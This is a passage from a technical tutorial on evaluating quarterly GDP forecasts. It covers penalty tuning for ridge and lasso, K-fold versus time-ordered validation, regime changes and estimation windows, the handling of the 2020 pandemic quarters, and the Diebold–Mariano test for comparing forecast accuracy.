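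Recent work on quarterly targets uses similar designs. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) makes 39 quarterly nowcasts (estimates of the current quarter) and retunes ridge, lasso and elastic net for each. It scores every setting on ten folds, training on earlier observations and testing on the last one in each fold. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) trains on the first five-sixths of each window and validates on the last sixth. One window, from 1996Q4 to 2011Q3, also has 60 quarters, which leaves ten for validation.

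Ten or twelve errors are too few to choose the penalty reliably. In the example with 16 features, the mean squared error is 0.47 lower at λ = 48 than with no penalty, but over 12 inner quarters the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.8. No penalty would therefore look better than the best penalty in more than one sample in four. Doubling the inner period to 24 quarters lowers that share only to about one in five, and leaves the first inner model just 36 quarters to train on.

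### Why the lowest validation error is too low

The RMSE of the winning λ over its inner quarters tends to understate its future error, because choosing the smallest validation error favours candidates that were lucky in those quarters. Suppose that 20 unrelated methods all have a true RMSE of 2 points. Over 12 quarters, the lowest measured RMSE among them will typically be about 1.25.

Trying twenty values of λ inflates the best validation score much less than trying twenty unrelated models would, because neighbouring values give nearly the same forecasts. The inflation grows when the search also covers lag lengths, groups of features and types of model. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched thousands of combinations of network size, penalty and loss function to forecast US unemployment one month ahead. They chose the settings on data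 from 1980 to 1999, kept them fixed, and measured accuracy from 2000 onwards, because the validation scores were not out-of-sample results. In their experience, the gap in accuracy between the two periods is usually small if the search is not too large and the economy has no major break.

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) forecast the monthly growth of US industrial production from 130 indicators, averaging over many models. The single model that did best in hindsight, over all the test periods, had a mean squared error about 20 percent lower than the averaged forecast. They warn that some of this gap is overfitting, since nobody could have picked that model at the time.

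In the nested design, the RMSE of the 40 outer errors is the number to report. It already includes the extra error from choosing λ badly, which a real forecaster would also face.

A coarser grid makes it less likely that a λ is selected by chance. If each value is four times the previous one, some value always lies within a factor of two of the best λ, which raises the RMSE by less than 1 percent in the example. Chen and colleagues similarly found that coarser and shifted grids changed the mean absolute error of decision trees by no more than about 1 percent. Using five values instead of 20 also reduces the number of fits from 9,600 to 2,400.

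Keeping λ steady between origins also helps. A λ that jumps from 12 to 192 and back as single quarters enter and leave the inner window reflects noise, and it makes the forecasts jump too. The forecaster can retune every two years, which requires five choices instead of 40, or choose λ once from data up to 2015. A popular rule in machine learning takes the strongest penalty whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. With 12 quarters, however, that standard error is about 40 percent of the mean squared error, more than the difference between no penalty and an unlimited one, so the rule would nearly always choose the historical average.

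### K-fold or time order for tuning

Chen and colleagues prefer time-ordered tuning to a random validation set. The strongest contrary evidence comes from *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, in which Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanovic and Surprenant forecast five monthly US indicators from 1980 to 2017 and compared several ways of choosing a model's settings. They concluded that standard K-fold is the best practice for tuning.

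One way to choose the settings was random five-fold cross-validation within the training data. Another kept the data in time order and scored the settings on the most recent 25 percent of the training data. The baseline was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs no validation data because it adds a penalty for each extra coefficient to the training error. A supplement repeats the comparison with quarterly data for GDP, consumption, investment, income and prices. The table shows the change from BIC, in percentage points, in the share of variance explained out of sample.

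| Data and features | Random five-fold | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, many indicators | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Monthly, past values of the target only | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Quarterly, many indicators | −8.3 | −6.7 |
| Quarterly, past values of the target only | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The recommendation of K-fold rests on the monthly results, which favour it slightly, because the quarterly results do not support it. In the quarterly data with many indicators, both kinds of cross-validation did clearly worse than BIC, and the difference between the two kinds was smaller than the standard error of either figure. With past values only, time-ordered tuning came out ahead.

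Recessions are the exception. With many quarterly indicators, K-fold was about 3.6 points better than BIC in recessions and 9.7 points worse at other times, while time-ordered tuning was worse in both. Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors suggest that settings chosen on a recent calm stretch fail when the economy turns, because in their monthly results larger models did better in recessions and smaller ones in expansions. The running example has this problem at its first origin, where time-ordered tuning scores each λ on 12 calm quarters from 2013 to 2015. K-fold scores it on all 58 rows, eight of them from recessions.

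These comparisons concern the number of lags and factors in linear models, not λ. The supplement's results for GDP growth one quarter ahead are more relevant to λ. They give the RMSE of penalised regressions on the full set of indicators, divided by that of an autoregression.

| Penalty | λ tuned in time order | λ tuned by K-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.082 | 1.191 |
| Lasso | 1.076 | 0.994 |
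| Elastic net | 1.061 | 1.015 |

K-fold was better for two penalties and worse for the third, and only one of the six models beat the autoregression. A factor model tuned by BIC had a ratio of 0.884, so the method of compressing the indicators mattered more than the tuning method.

*Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) uses an expanding training window but draws its validation points at random from a larger set, on the grounds that the standard time-ordered approach suits normal economic periods.

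Much of the dispute disappears once choosing λ is separated from reporting accuracy. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, explain that a validation scheme can give the closest estimates of the true errors on average and still rank the models wrongly, or rank them correctly with worse estimates. They used ten schemes to choose among 50 autoregressive models for each of 3,111 series. With these schemes, they picked the best model 7 to 10 percent of the time, against 2 percent for a random pick, but the chosen model's RMSE was on average only 0.28 to 0.58 percent above the best model's. Most of the series were daily with at least 500 observations, and the gap in RMSE was considerably larger for the shorter series.

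That study and Goulet Coulombe et al. do not contradict Hassanat and Altarawneh's quarterly tests, in which shuffling made the errors look too small, because the first two concern how to choose λ and the tests concern how to report forecast error. If K-fold picks a poor λ inside the training window, the outer forecasts get worse and the reported RMSE rises, so the mistake cannot make the method look good.

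For the running example, K-fold inside the training window is a reasonable way to choose a coarse λ at one quarter ahead. At four quarters ahead, the forecaster should use blocks with a gap or the nested design.

### A few predictors or many?

The choice between ridge and lasso depends partly on whether a few indicators hold most of the predictive information or many hold a little each. Giannone and colleagues examined this with a model that separately estimates the probability that a predictor belongs in the regression and how strongly to shrink the coefficients of those that do. The lasso sets some coefficients to zero by construction, so its results cannot show whether only a few indicators matter.

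They applied the model to six well-known data sets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. Only one, on crime rates in US states, clearly favoured a model with only a few predictors. For industrial production, the best models included about 30 of the 130 indicators, but the data did not show which 30, and no indicator was systematically left out. Larger models needed stronger shrinkage. In forecasting tests, models limited to five or ten predictors usually did worse than the average over all models, and picking a single small model was worse still.

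One of the six data sets, close in size to the running example, has 68 yearly observations of the return on US shares over Treasury bills and 16 predictors of it. It contained almost no information about how many predictors to include, and the running example's 60 quarters and 16 features are unlikely to contain much more.

The indicators the lasso selects are a poor guide to what drives growth. Chi and colleagues report earlier research in which the lasso forecast about as well as ridge but its selection of predictors was unstable. In an evaluation with 40 origins, the lasso may keep employment at one origin and industrial production at the next, even though the forecast hardly changes.

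Not everyone accepts that economic data favour many predictors. The mixed-frequency study from 2026 assumes that the signal sits in a small subset of series and that most of the others add noise. The two views can be reconciled because indicators that move together can replace one another, so a small set may forecast well without being the only set that does. Ridge is the safer default for a short quarterly sample, and the elastic net is a reasonable alternative when many of the candidate indicators are doubtful.

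### What the penalty does to the evaluation

Regularisation makes forecasts steadier from one origin to the next. Suppose a model with one standardised feature is trained on 60 quarters, and in the next quarter the feature is three standard deviations above its mean and growth is 5 points above the forecast. Adding that quarter to the training window moves the least-squares coefficient by 15/69, or 0.22. With λ = 48, the coefficient moves by 15/117, or 0.13. The errors of a penalised model therefore depend less on which unusual quarters are in the training window.

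Regularisation also reduces overfitting to noise. An unpenalised regression with 50 useless features has a very low training error but makes very poor forecasts. A well-chosen ridge penalty pulls its forecasts towards the historical average, so the useless features do little harm. The result of comparing a small and a large set of indicators then depends more on the information in them and less on the number of coefficients.

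The penalty does not protect against leakage, because it removes features that predict poorly and a leaked feature predicts well. On pure noise without a penalty, the leaky centred average seemed to cut the RMSE by 18 percent. With λ = 20 and 60 quarters, its coefficient shrank by 25 percent, but the apparent gain was still 17 percent.

Tuning the penalty can make the effect of a leaked feature worse. If the leak is also present in the inner validation quarters, validation error is lowest when the penalty barely shrinks the leaked feature's coefficient, so tuning chooses a small λ. The lasso may also drop genuine indicators and keep the leaked one, which then looks important. When noisy quarterly data lead to a λ near zero at almost every origin, or when one feature keeps nearly all of its coefficient while the others shrink to zero, the forecaster should check the features' dates before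 trusting the result.

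## What does a regime change do to the measured accuracy?

A forecaster who picks a penalty, window or model by its past errors assumes that the next quarters will resemble the earlier ones. After a regime change they don't, and a rolling-origin evaluation then averages errors from different conditions.

### Breaks, drift and temporary extremes

A structural break is a sudden change that lasts. One came in the mid-1980s, when the volatility of several American macroeconomic series fell sharply at the start of the Great Moderation. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) gives another example, the abrupt change in relationships among macroeconomic variables during the 2008 financial crisis. Drift is a slow change, such as average growth that falls by a tenth of a point each year. A temporary extreme lasts a few quarters, like the collapse and rebound of 2020.

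Forecasters can often tell a temporary shock from a lasting change only afterwards. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, notes that the 2021 surge in US inflation proved more persistent than economists had first expected. A test that treats the surge as lasting from its first quarter therefore relies on hindsight.

A change in the economy need not change a model's accuracy, and accuracy can change while the model's coefficients stay the same. Rossi shows this with simple models. Suppose that growth depends on a feature x with coefficient β, and that a forecaster ignores x and always forecasts average growth. The expected squared error is σ² + β² × (variance of x), where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ², β and the variance of x are all 1, the error is 2. If β halves and the variance of x quadruples, the error is still 2. If β stays at 1 and the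 variance of x quadruples, the error rises to 5. Rossi concludes that forecasters should check whether accuracy has changed instead of testing for breaks in the coefficients.

Growth became steadier during the Great Moderation, which lowered the RMSE of almost any method. A lower RMSE in the 1990s than in the 1970s is therefore no evidence of better forecasting. Dividing a method's RMSE by that of a benchmark over the same quarters removes much of this effect.

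### How much history to keep

Suppose that growth is a constant average plus noise with variance σ², and that the average shifted by δ exactly k quarters before the origin. The method forecasts the average of its training data. An expanding window of n quarters contains n − k quarters from before the shift, so its average is wrong by δ(n − k)/n. Noise in the training data adds σ²/n to the squared error, and noise in the forecast quarter adds σ². The expected squared error is therefore

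σ² + σ²/n + δ²((n − k)/n)²

A rolling window of w quarters that lies entirely after the shift has no bias but averages fewer quarters, so its expected squared error is

σ²(1 + 1/w)

The table uses n = 80, k = w = 20 and σ = 1. The last column is for a forecast halfway between the other two.

| Shift δ | Expanding, 80 quarters | Rolling, 20 quarters | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
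| 0 | 1.013 | 1.050 | 1.022 |
| 0.2 | 1.035 | 1.050 | 1.028 |
| 0.5 | 1.153 | 1.050 | 1.057 |
| 1 | 1.575 | 1.050 | 1.163 |

With a small shift, the old data do more good than harm. The two windows are equally accurate when

δ² = σ²(1/k + 1/(n − k))

which here gives δ = 0.26. The right-hand side is also the variance of the difference between the average of the new quarters and the average of the old ones. Dropping the old quarters therefore pays once the true shift exceeds one standard error of that difference, but a conventional test detects a shift of two standard errors only about half the time. If the noise in GDP growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall in average growth of between half a point and one point is large enough to matter and too small to detect reliably.

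Changes in volatility alter the trade-off between expanding and rolling windows. If the average stayed the same but the old quarters had three times the noise of the new ones, as might happen after a decline in volatility like the Great Moderation, estimation error would add 0.088 to the squared error with the expanding window and 0.050 with the rolling one.

In the earlier example, average growth fell by one point after quarter 60. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the mean squared error over the 40 one-quarter forecasts averages about 1.62 for the expanding window and 1.23 for a 20-quarter rolling window. The rolling window's expected squared error falls to 1.05 after 20 quarters and stays there, so the average of 1.23 overstates the expected error of a forecast made in 2026, unless another shift comes. If the shift had come 40 quarters before the first origin, the same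 window would have scored 1.05 throughout. The date of the break can therefore determine which window scores better in a test.

### Choosing a window or averaging several

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, asked how many quarters from before a break the best window contains. For the simple case above, their answer is that old quarters should make up a share of the window equal to

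σ² / (2kδ²)

or the whole history if this exceeds 1. With k = 4 and δ = 0.5, the share is one half, so the best window has four old quarters and four new ones. Its expected squared error is 1.19, compared with 1.25 for the four new quarters alone. With k = 20 and δ = 1, the share is 2.5 percent, or about half a quarter. Old data are thus most useful soon after a break or when the break is small. They are also more useful if volatility rose at the break, because the older data are then less noisy.

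The formula needs the date and size of the break, which forecasters can only estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several practical methods on 5,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. The target depended on its previous value and one other variable. In the results below, the break came 25 observations before the forecast, and each number is a method's mean squared error divided by that of an expanding window.

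| What changed | Only data after the estimated break | Window with the best recent errors | Average over many windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Coefficient from 1 to 1.5 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Coefficient from 1 to 2 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Noise four times as large | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |
| Noise half as large | 1.008 | 1.024 | 1.017 |

The first method runs a statistical test for breaks and discards the data before the last break it finds. The second tries each possible starting date, forecasts the last 25 observations and keeps the date with the lowest error. The third makes a forecast from every starting date and averages them. Discarding the old data works best for large breaks because they are easy to detect. For smaller breaks, averaging does better and needs no break date. Using the optimal-share formula with estimated break dates and sizes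 was generally slightly worse than simply discarding the old data, because the estimates were poor.

The gains would be smaller for GDP growth, which is less persistent than the simulated series. Those series had a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous value, so wrong coefficients noticeably reduced accuracy. Averaging is a low-risk precaution, since the accuracy losses in the first row are 3 percent or less.

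In Pesaran and Pick's *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, averaging over windows beat the estimated-break method with 100 observations and a shift of up to three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation, but did worse when the shift was one full standard deviation. On weekly returns for 20 share-index futures, averaging gave an RMSE about 3 percent lower than the estimated-break method, but a plain expanding window did almost as well as averaging.

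Recent work also supports choosing the window from the data. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that this reduced accuracy only slightly when nothing changed and cut a factor model's RMSE by at least 28 percent when there was a break or drift. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a stability rule that rejects a longer window when its estimate fits the recent data worse than the short window's estimate by more than a set threshold. Its worked example has 250 observations on each side of the break, far more than a quarterly forecaster has.

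On monthly American inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 120 to 240 months (10 to 20 years) gave the most accurate forecasts one month ahead. The comparison covers the whole test period, so a forecaster in 1988 could not have used it to choose a window. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the window has to be chosen by an inner evaluation at each origin, as λ is. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window of at least two to three times the number of coefficients, or 12 to 18 rows for the running example's regression.

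Instead of using a sharp cut-off, a forecaster can give each quarter slightly less weight than the next. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests averaging forecasts made with different weightings, in which each quarter gets between 0.96 and 0.99 times the weight of the next. At 0.96, a quarter has half the weight of the newest one after 17 quarters, and at 0.99, after 69. The paper also warns that no fully satisfactory way to choose windows or weights seems to exist. It notes that short windows before the financial crisis contained no trace of earlier turbulence, which shows how a window that lets a model adapt quickly to a calm period can leave it badly prepared for the end of that period.

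### How a few quarters decide the score

Temporary extremes can affect the score more than breaks do. If a model misses 39 test quarters by 2 points each and one by 30 points, the squared errors add up to 156 + 900 = 1,056. The RMSE is then 5.14 points, and 85 percent of the squared error comes from one quarter. A second model that misses the 39 ordinary quarters by 2.5 points and the extreme one by 28 has a slightly lower RMSE, 5.07, although its errors are 25 percent larger in every quarter but one. The MAE ranks the first model ahead, at 2.7 points against 3.1.

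Extreme quarters also distort benchmarks. The naive forecast for 2020Q3 repeats the previous quarter's fall of about 28 percent, but growth was 35 percent, so the forecast misses by about 63 points. That error would give an RMSE of about 10 over 40 quarters even if all the others were zero. A model can therefore beat the naive forecast over the whole test period because of one quarter, which is another reason to report the historical average as well.

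The fitted coefficients are equally sensitive to extreme quarters. Suppose that growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across 76 ordinary training rows, and that the coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.3. Adding a quarter 30 points below average, followed by one 33 points above, with average quarters on either side, changes the least-squares coefficient from 0.3 to −0.34. For years afterwards, the model would forecast below-average growth after every above-average quarter.

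### Treating the 2020 quarters

The simplest response is to drop the extreme quarters from training, which restores the coefficient of 0.3 in the example. With two lags, 2020Q2 and 2020Q3 appear as a target or a feature in four rows (the targets from 2020Q2 to 2021Q1), so all four must be dropped. The forecast row can't be dropped, however. On 15 August 2020, the latest growth rate was the collapse itself, 30 points below average, and a coefficient of 0.3 would have produced a forecast 9 points below average just before the rebound.

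Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, proposed down-weighting instead. A VAR, or vector autoregression, forecasts several variables from the past values of all of them. They write the error in period t as

sₜεₜ

where ε is an ordinary error and s equals 1 until the pandemic. They estimate a separate s for each of March, April and May 2020, and then let it decline towards 1. Dividing the target and the features of each row by its s turns the problem back into an ordinary regression. For monthly American data, the three values were about 17, 70 and 20, so April 2020 counted about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. In the quarterly example above, s = 10 for the two affected rows would give a coefficient of 0.27.

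When Lenza and Primiceri treated the pandemic months as ordinary data, the estimated responses to a rise in unemployment became explosive. Dropping the months gave nearly the same coefficients as down-weighting them, but it made the forecast ranges much too narrow, because the model assumed that volatility had immediately returned to normal. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), concludes more cautiously that dropping the months "may underestimate uncertainty". In the 2020 version, Lenza and Primiceri had to assume how quickly volatility would decline, because the data ended in May.

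*Pandemic Priors* compares the two approaches in a single framework, where dropping the pandemic months is the limiting case. The best setting discounted most, but not all, of the pandemic's signal.

A third response is to use a robust loss, which penalizes large errors less than squaring does. The Huber loss, for example, squares errors up to a threshold c and counts a larger error e as 2c|e| − c². With c = 4, the 30-point miss counts as 224 instead of 900. In training, this limits the effect of an extreme target. It gives little protection against an extreme feature, such as the lag-1 value of −28 percent in the row for 2020Q3, because a single such row can pull the fitted line close to itself.

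Whichever treatment the forecaster chooses, the rule must have been usable at each origin. By August 2020, anyone could have decided to drop the second quarter, but code written in 2026 should still state the rule in a form that runs at every origin. For example, the rule could drop training targets more than five standard deviations from the mean of the earlier data. That rule would keep the −8 percent of late 2008, which is about four standard deviations below the mean.

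The best way to score forecasts across a regime change is to report errors by period. In the running example, the forecaster can give one RMSE for the 16 quarters from 2016 to 2019, one for the 20 quarters from 2021 to 2025, and the four errors of 2020 individually, next to the RMSE for all 40. The forecaster should fix the period dates before looking at the errors, since it is easy to find boundaries that favour a preferred model.

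The extreme quarters may be the ones that matter most, which is a serious objection to setting them apart. A central bank or a firm can cope with a forecast that is half a point off in a normal year, but a missed collapse does great damage. However, one event reveals little about skill at forecasting extremes, and the horizon matters a great deal. The four-quarter forecast of 2020Q2 dates from 15 August 2019, before the virus was known, so a method that did well there predicted a slump for some unrelated reason. The one-quarter forecast dates from 15 May 2020, a week after the April employment report, and a method that used that report to forecast a deep slump did something useful. Listing the errors for the extreme quarters separately keeps this evidence visible without letting it decide the comparison of the other 36 quarters.

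### Penalties before and after a break

A regime change also affects the accuracy of a regularised model by changing the best λ, which is the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient. If σ = 2 and β = 0.3 in a calm period, the best λ is about 44. If the coefficient then rises to 1, the best λ falls to 4. Even with 60 quarters of data from the new regime, λ = 44 keeps only 57 percent of the coefficient. When the feature is three standard deviations below its mean, as employment growth may be in a recession, shrinkage alone makes the forecast about 1.3 points too high. Retuning corrects this slowly, because with 12 inner validation quarters, half still come from the old regime six quarters after the break.

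Including extreme observations in the tuning data can be worse than leaving them out. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the pandemic months as ordinary data, their tuning procedure produced much less shrinkage, because the model could fit the huge swings only by changing its coefficients a lot. Hartwig found the opposite effect, more shrinkage, in quarterly American data. Bayesian VARs use a prior, an initial assumption about the coefficients that works like a ridge penalty. In the common Minnesota prior, the penalty on a variable's coefficients depends on how volatile that variable has been. The table shows how much the volatility estimates rose when the data ran to 2022Q1 instead of 2019Q4.

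| Variable | Standard estimate | Median-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 6.46 times | 0.96 times |
| Unemployment rate | 4.79 times | 0.99 times |
| Real GDP | 2.31 times | 1.00 times |
| Consumer prices | 1.13 times | 1.01 times |

The penalty depends on the square of the volatility, so for employment it became about 42 times as strong. This almost removed the link between employment and prices from the model. Forecasts of real activity improved early in the pandemic, but a model with 20 variables then failed to capture the inflation of 2021. The median-based estimate in the last column uses the median absolute deviation of the residuals from a median regression, and a few extreme quarters hardly change it. A ridge regression on standardised features is also sensitive to extreme quarters, so the forecaster can standardise with a median-based measure there too.

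A penalty can also pull coefficients towards their old values instead of towards zero:

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ(β − β_old)²

Suppose there are 20 quarters since the break, σ = 2, and the old coefficient is known. Estimating the new coefficient from these quarters alone has an expected squared error of 0.20. With λ = 20, the estimate lies halfway between the old coefficient and the new estimate. The expected squared error is then 0.07 if the coefficient changed by 0.3, and 0.30 if it changed by 1. The penalty helps when the change is less than about 0.77. Choosing λ involves the same trade-off as choosing the window, but the old data enter through the penalty.

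### Drifting coefficients as a ridge problem

If the economy drifts, the forecaster can let the coefficients change every quarter. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, starts from the usual model, in which each quarter's coefficient equals the last one plus a small random step. Estimating it amounts to minimising

Σ(yₜ − xₜβₜ)² + λ Σ(βₜ − βₜ₋₁)²

The penalty applies to changes in the coefficient, not its size. To turn this into an ordinary ridge regression, write each coefficient as the starting value plus all the steps since then, and treat the steps as the unknowns. With one feature and four quarters, the table of inputs becomes:

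| Quarter | Starting value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x₃ | x₃ | x₃ | 0 |
| 4 | x₄ | x₄ | x₄ | x₄ |

A ridge penalty on the steps then gives the same answer as the original problem. The starting value should have a lighter penalty or none. With six coefficients in each of 60 quarters, the model has 360 unknowns for 60 rows, so it is unusable without the penalty.

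With one feature, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the steps. A very large λ gives constant coefficients, as in an ordinary regression on the expanding window. If the only feature is the constant, the ridge model reduces to a drifting average with exponentially declining weights on older quarters. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 points for the noise and 0.1 points for the quarterly steps, λ is 400, and each quarter gets about 95 percent of the weight of the quarter after it.

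Goulet Coulombe reports sizeable forecasting gains for inflation and interest rates, where economists have long suspected that coefficients change. The method chooses λ by cross-validation. If a random fold holds out one quarter, the model can estimate that quarter's coefficient from the quarters on both sides, but a forecaster has only the earlier quarters. Random folds may therefore lead to a λ that allows more drift than a forecast can exploit. The forecaster also has to re-estimate the path of the coefficients at each origin, as with a two-sided trend filter. A penalty on squared steps spreads a sudden break over several quarters, so the method suits gradual drift better.

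### Accuracy that changes over time

When conditions change, the better of two methods may also change, so their average errors can be equal even though each was clearly better for years. Rossi gives an example from monthly exchange rates between the pound and the dollar. The mean squared error was 0.0245 for the random walk, which forecasts no change, and 0.0249 for a model that uses the difference between the two countries' interest rates. But the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards.

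Giacomini and Rossi's *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* introduced the fluctuation test to detect such patterns. It works as follows.

1. For each test quarter, subtract one method's squared error from the other's.
2. Average these differences over a block of m consecutive quarters and divide by an estimate of the standard error.
3. Move the block forward one quarter and repeat until the end of the test period.
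4. Take the largest value in size and compare it with a critical value that allows for having looked at many blocks.

If the largest value exceeds the critical value, the two methods were not equally accurate throughout, and the sequence of values shows when each did better. The test suits gradual changes. For a single large switch, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the one-time reversal test, which compares the average difference before and after every possible date. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying standard structural-break tests to the differences instead.

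Checking successive blocks can also reveal bias in a single method's forecasts. American inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. A conventional test for bias gave p-values of about 0.8 for both, because the errors cancelled. A version that checks successive blocks rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased for both.

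In the running example, the test has only 40 errors. The R function by Krueger allows blocks of 10 to 90 percent of the test period and uses half by default. The default gives 21 blocks of 20 quarters, and 19 of them contain 2020Q2 or 2020Q3, so the block averages mostly show how the two methods did in those two quarters. With blocks of 12 quarters, 16 of the 29 blocks contain neither quarter, but each average is noisier. Trying several block lengths and reporting the most striking result requires its own correction. A plot of the running total of the differences shows the same pattern without a test, and a large jump at one date means that a single quarter decided the comparison.

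### Which methods held up in crises

Evidence from actual crises is limited, since each supplies only a few quarters of data. The three-quarter-ahead forecasts that Rossi examined were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated the fall in output during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's forecasts were somewhat more accurate than those of professional forecasters in the slump and somewhat less accurate in the recovery. Rossi also cites a study by Ng and Wright, which found that the indicators that would have helped in the crisis differed from those that help in normal times. A model chosen for its accuracy from 2003 to 2007 would therefore probably have relied on the wrong indicators for the crisis.

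Hartwig compared several ways of handling the pandemic's extreme errors in Bayesian VARs, using samples ending between 2019Q4 and 2022Q1. Models with 20 variables and some protection against outliers did best, and the type of protection mattered little. The large version of Lenza and Primiceri's model was the most accurate overall. With at most ten origins, small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

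The 2026 evidence mostly concerns pretrained models. Carriero and colleagues cite a comparison by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian VAR on average, and by the widest margin in crises. They also cite work at the Bank for International Settlements in which BISTRO, a pretrained model adapted to macroeconomic data, correctly forecast that the 2021 inflation surge would persist.

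These results may arise because a model trained on many kinds of series has seen more sudden changes than a VAR fitted to one country's history. They may also arise because the model saw the outcomes in training, which helps most in crises. According to Carriero and colleagues, neither study rules out both exposure to the test period and revised data. Guerron-Quintana and co-authors found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample usually made it less accurate, which they attribute to overfitting. MACROCAST avoids the exposure problem, but its scores leave out the first half of 2020, so they provide no evidence about the collapse.

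## How sure can one be that one method beats another?

An average error over 40 quarters is only an estimate. Another 40 quarters from the same economy would have given a different number, so the method with the lower RMSE may be more accurate or may have the lower error by chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) illustrates this with two sources of US inflation forecasts, a survey of professional forecasters and the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. If the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds 1.92, the survey is more accurate in this sample, but one of the two would almost certainly have had a lower error even if they were equally accurate in the long run.

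### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test compares the gap between two methods with how much that gap varies from quarter to quarter. For each test quarter, the forecaster computes the loss difference

dₜ = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

which is positive when the model did better. With n test quarters and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂² / n)

where ω̂² estimates the variance of the differences, including the effect of any correlation between quarters. If the two methods are equally accurate and n is large, DM lies beyond ±1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Absolute errors or any other loss can replace the squares.

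At a horizon of one quarter, ω̂² can be the ordinary variance of the differences. At longer horizons, neighbouring errors are related even if the forecasts are as good as possible. At h = 4, the overlapping forecasts from origins 60 and 61 share the surprises of quarters 62 to 64, whereas forecasts made four quarters apart share none. The correlation therefore lasts h − 1 quarters, and the usual variance estimate is

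ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

where γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differences j quarters apart. For forecasts that could be improved, the correlation may last longer.

Overlap between forecast periods can greatly reduce the information in a set of errors. If the target is average growth over the next four quarters and each quarter's surprise is independent, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For normally distributed errors, the correlations of the loss differences are the squares of these, 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. The long-run variance of the loss differences, ω², is then 2.75 times their ordinary variance, γ₀, and 37 four-quarter errors contain about as much information as 13 independent ones.

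The estimate ω̂² also tends to be too small in short samples, which makes DM too large. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. For the running example's 37 errors at h = 4, the factor is √(30.32/37), or about 0.905. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.03, so the uncorrected statistic has to reach 2.24. For 40 errors at h = 1, the factor is 0.987 and hardly matters.

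Without such corrections, the test too often shows a difference between equally accurate methods. Staněk (2021) simulated two such methods forecasting one period ahead in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*. A test at the 5 percent level showed a significant difference 7.0 percent of the time with 50 forecast errors, 9.8 percent with 20 and 12.2 percent with 10.

At long horizons the variance estimate can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. With γ̂₀ = 1, γ̂₁ = −0.4 and γ̂₂ = −0.2, for example, ω̂² at h = 3 is −0.2. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports that this happens about 20 percent of the time with 16 errors at a horizon of six, and over 40 percent of the time with eight errors. It was rare with 64 errors. Diebold and Mariano originally suggested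 treating a negative estimate as zero, which means the test always finds a difference in that case. Treating it as a failure to find a difference is safer but makes the test less likely to detect a real one. In the paper's simulations, the best choice for longer horizons was a test by Coroneo and Iacone that always has a positive variance estimate.

### How many quarters it takes

Suppose that the model's squared error is on average 0.2 lower than the benchmark's, and that the quarterly differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Over 40 quarters,

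DM = 0.2 / (1/√40) = 1.26

which is well short of 1.96. Reaching 1.96 takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 quarters, or 24 years of test data. Even then the test would detect a true difference of 0.2 only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.2 as above it. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 196 quarters. With 40 quarters the chance is about one in four.

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations isn't small, since it corresponds to an RMSE about 8 percent below the benchmark's if the errors are normally distributed and the model uses its information fully. With a 5 percent improvement, roughly what a well-chosen ridge penalty gained over least squares in the earlier example, it would take about 150 quarters for the test statistic to reach 1.96.

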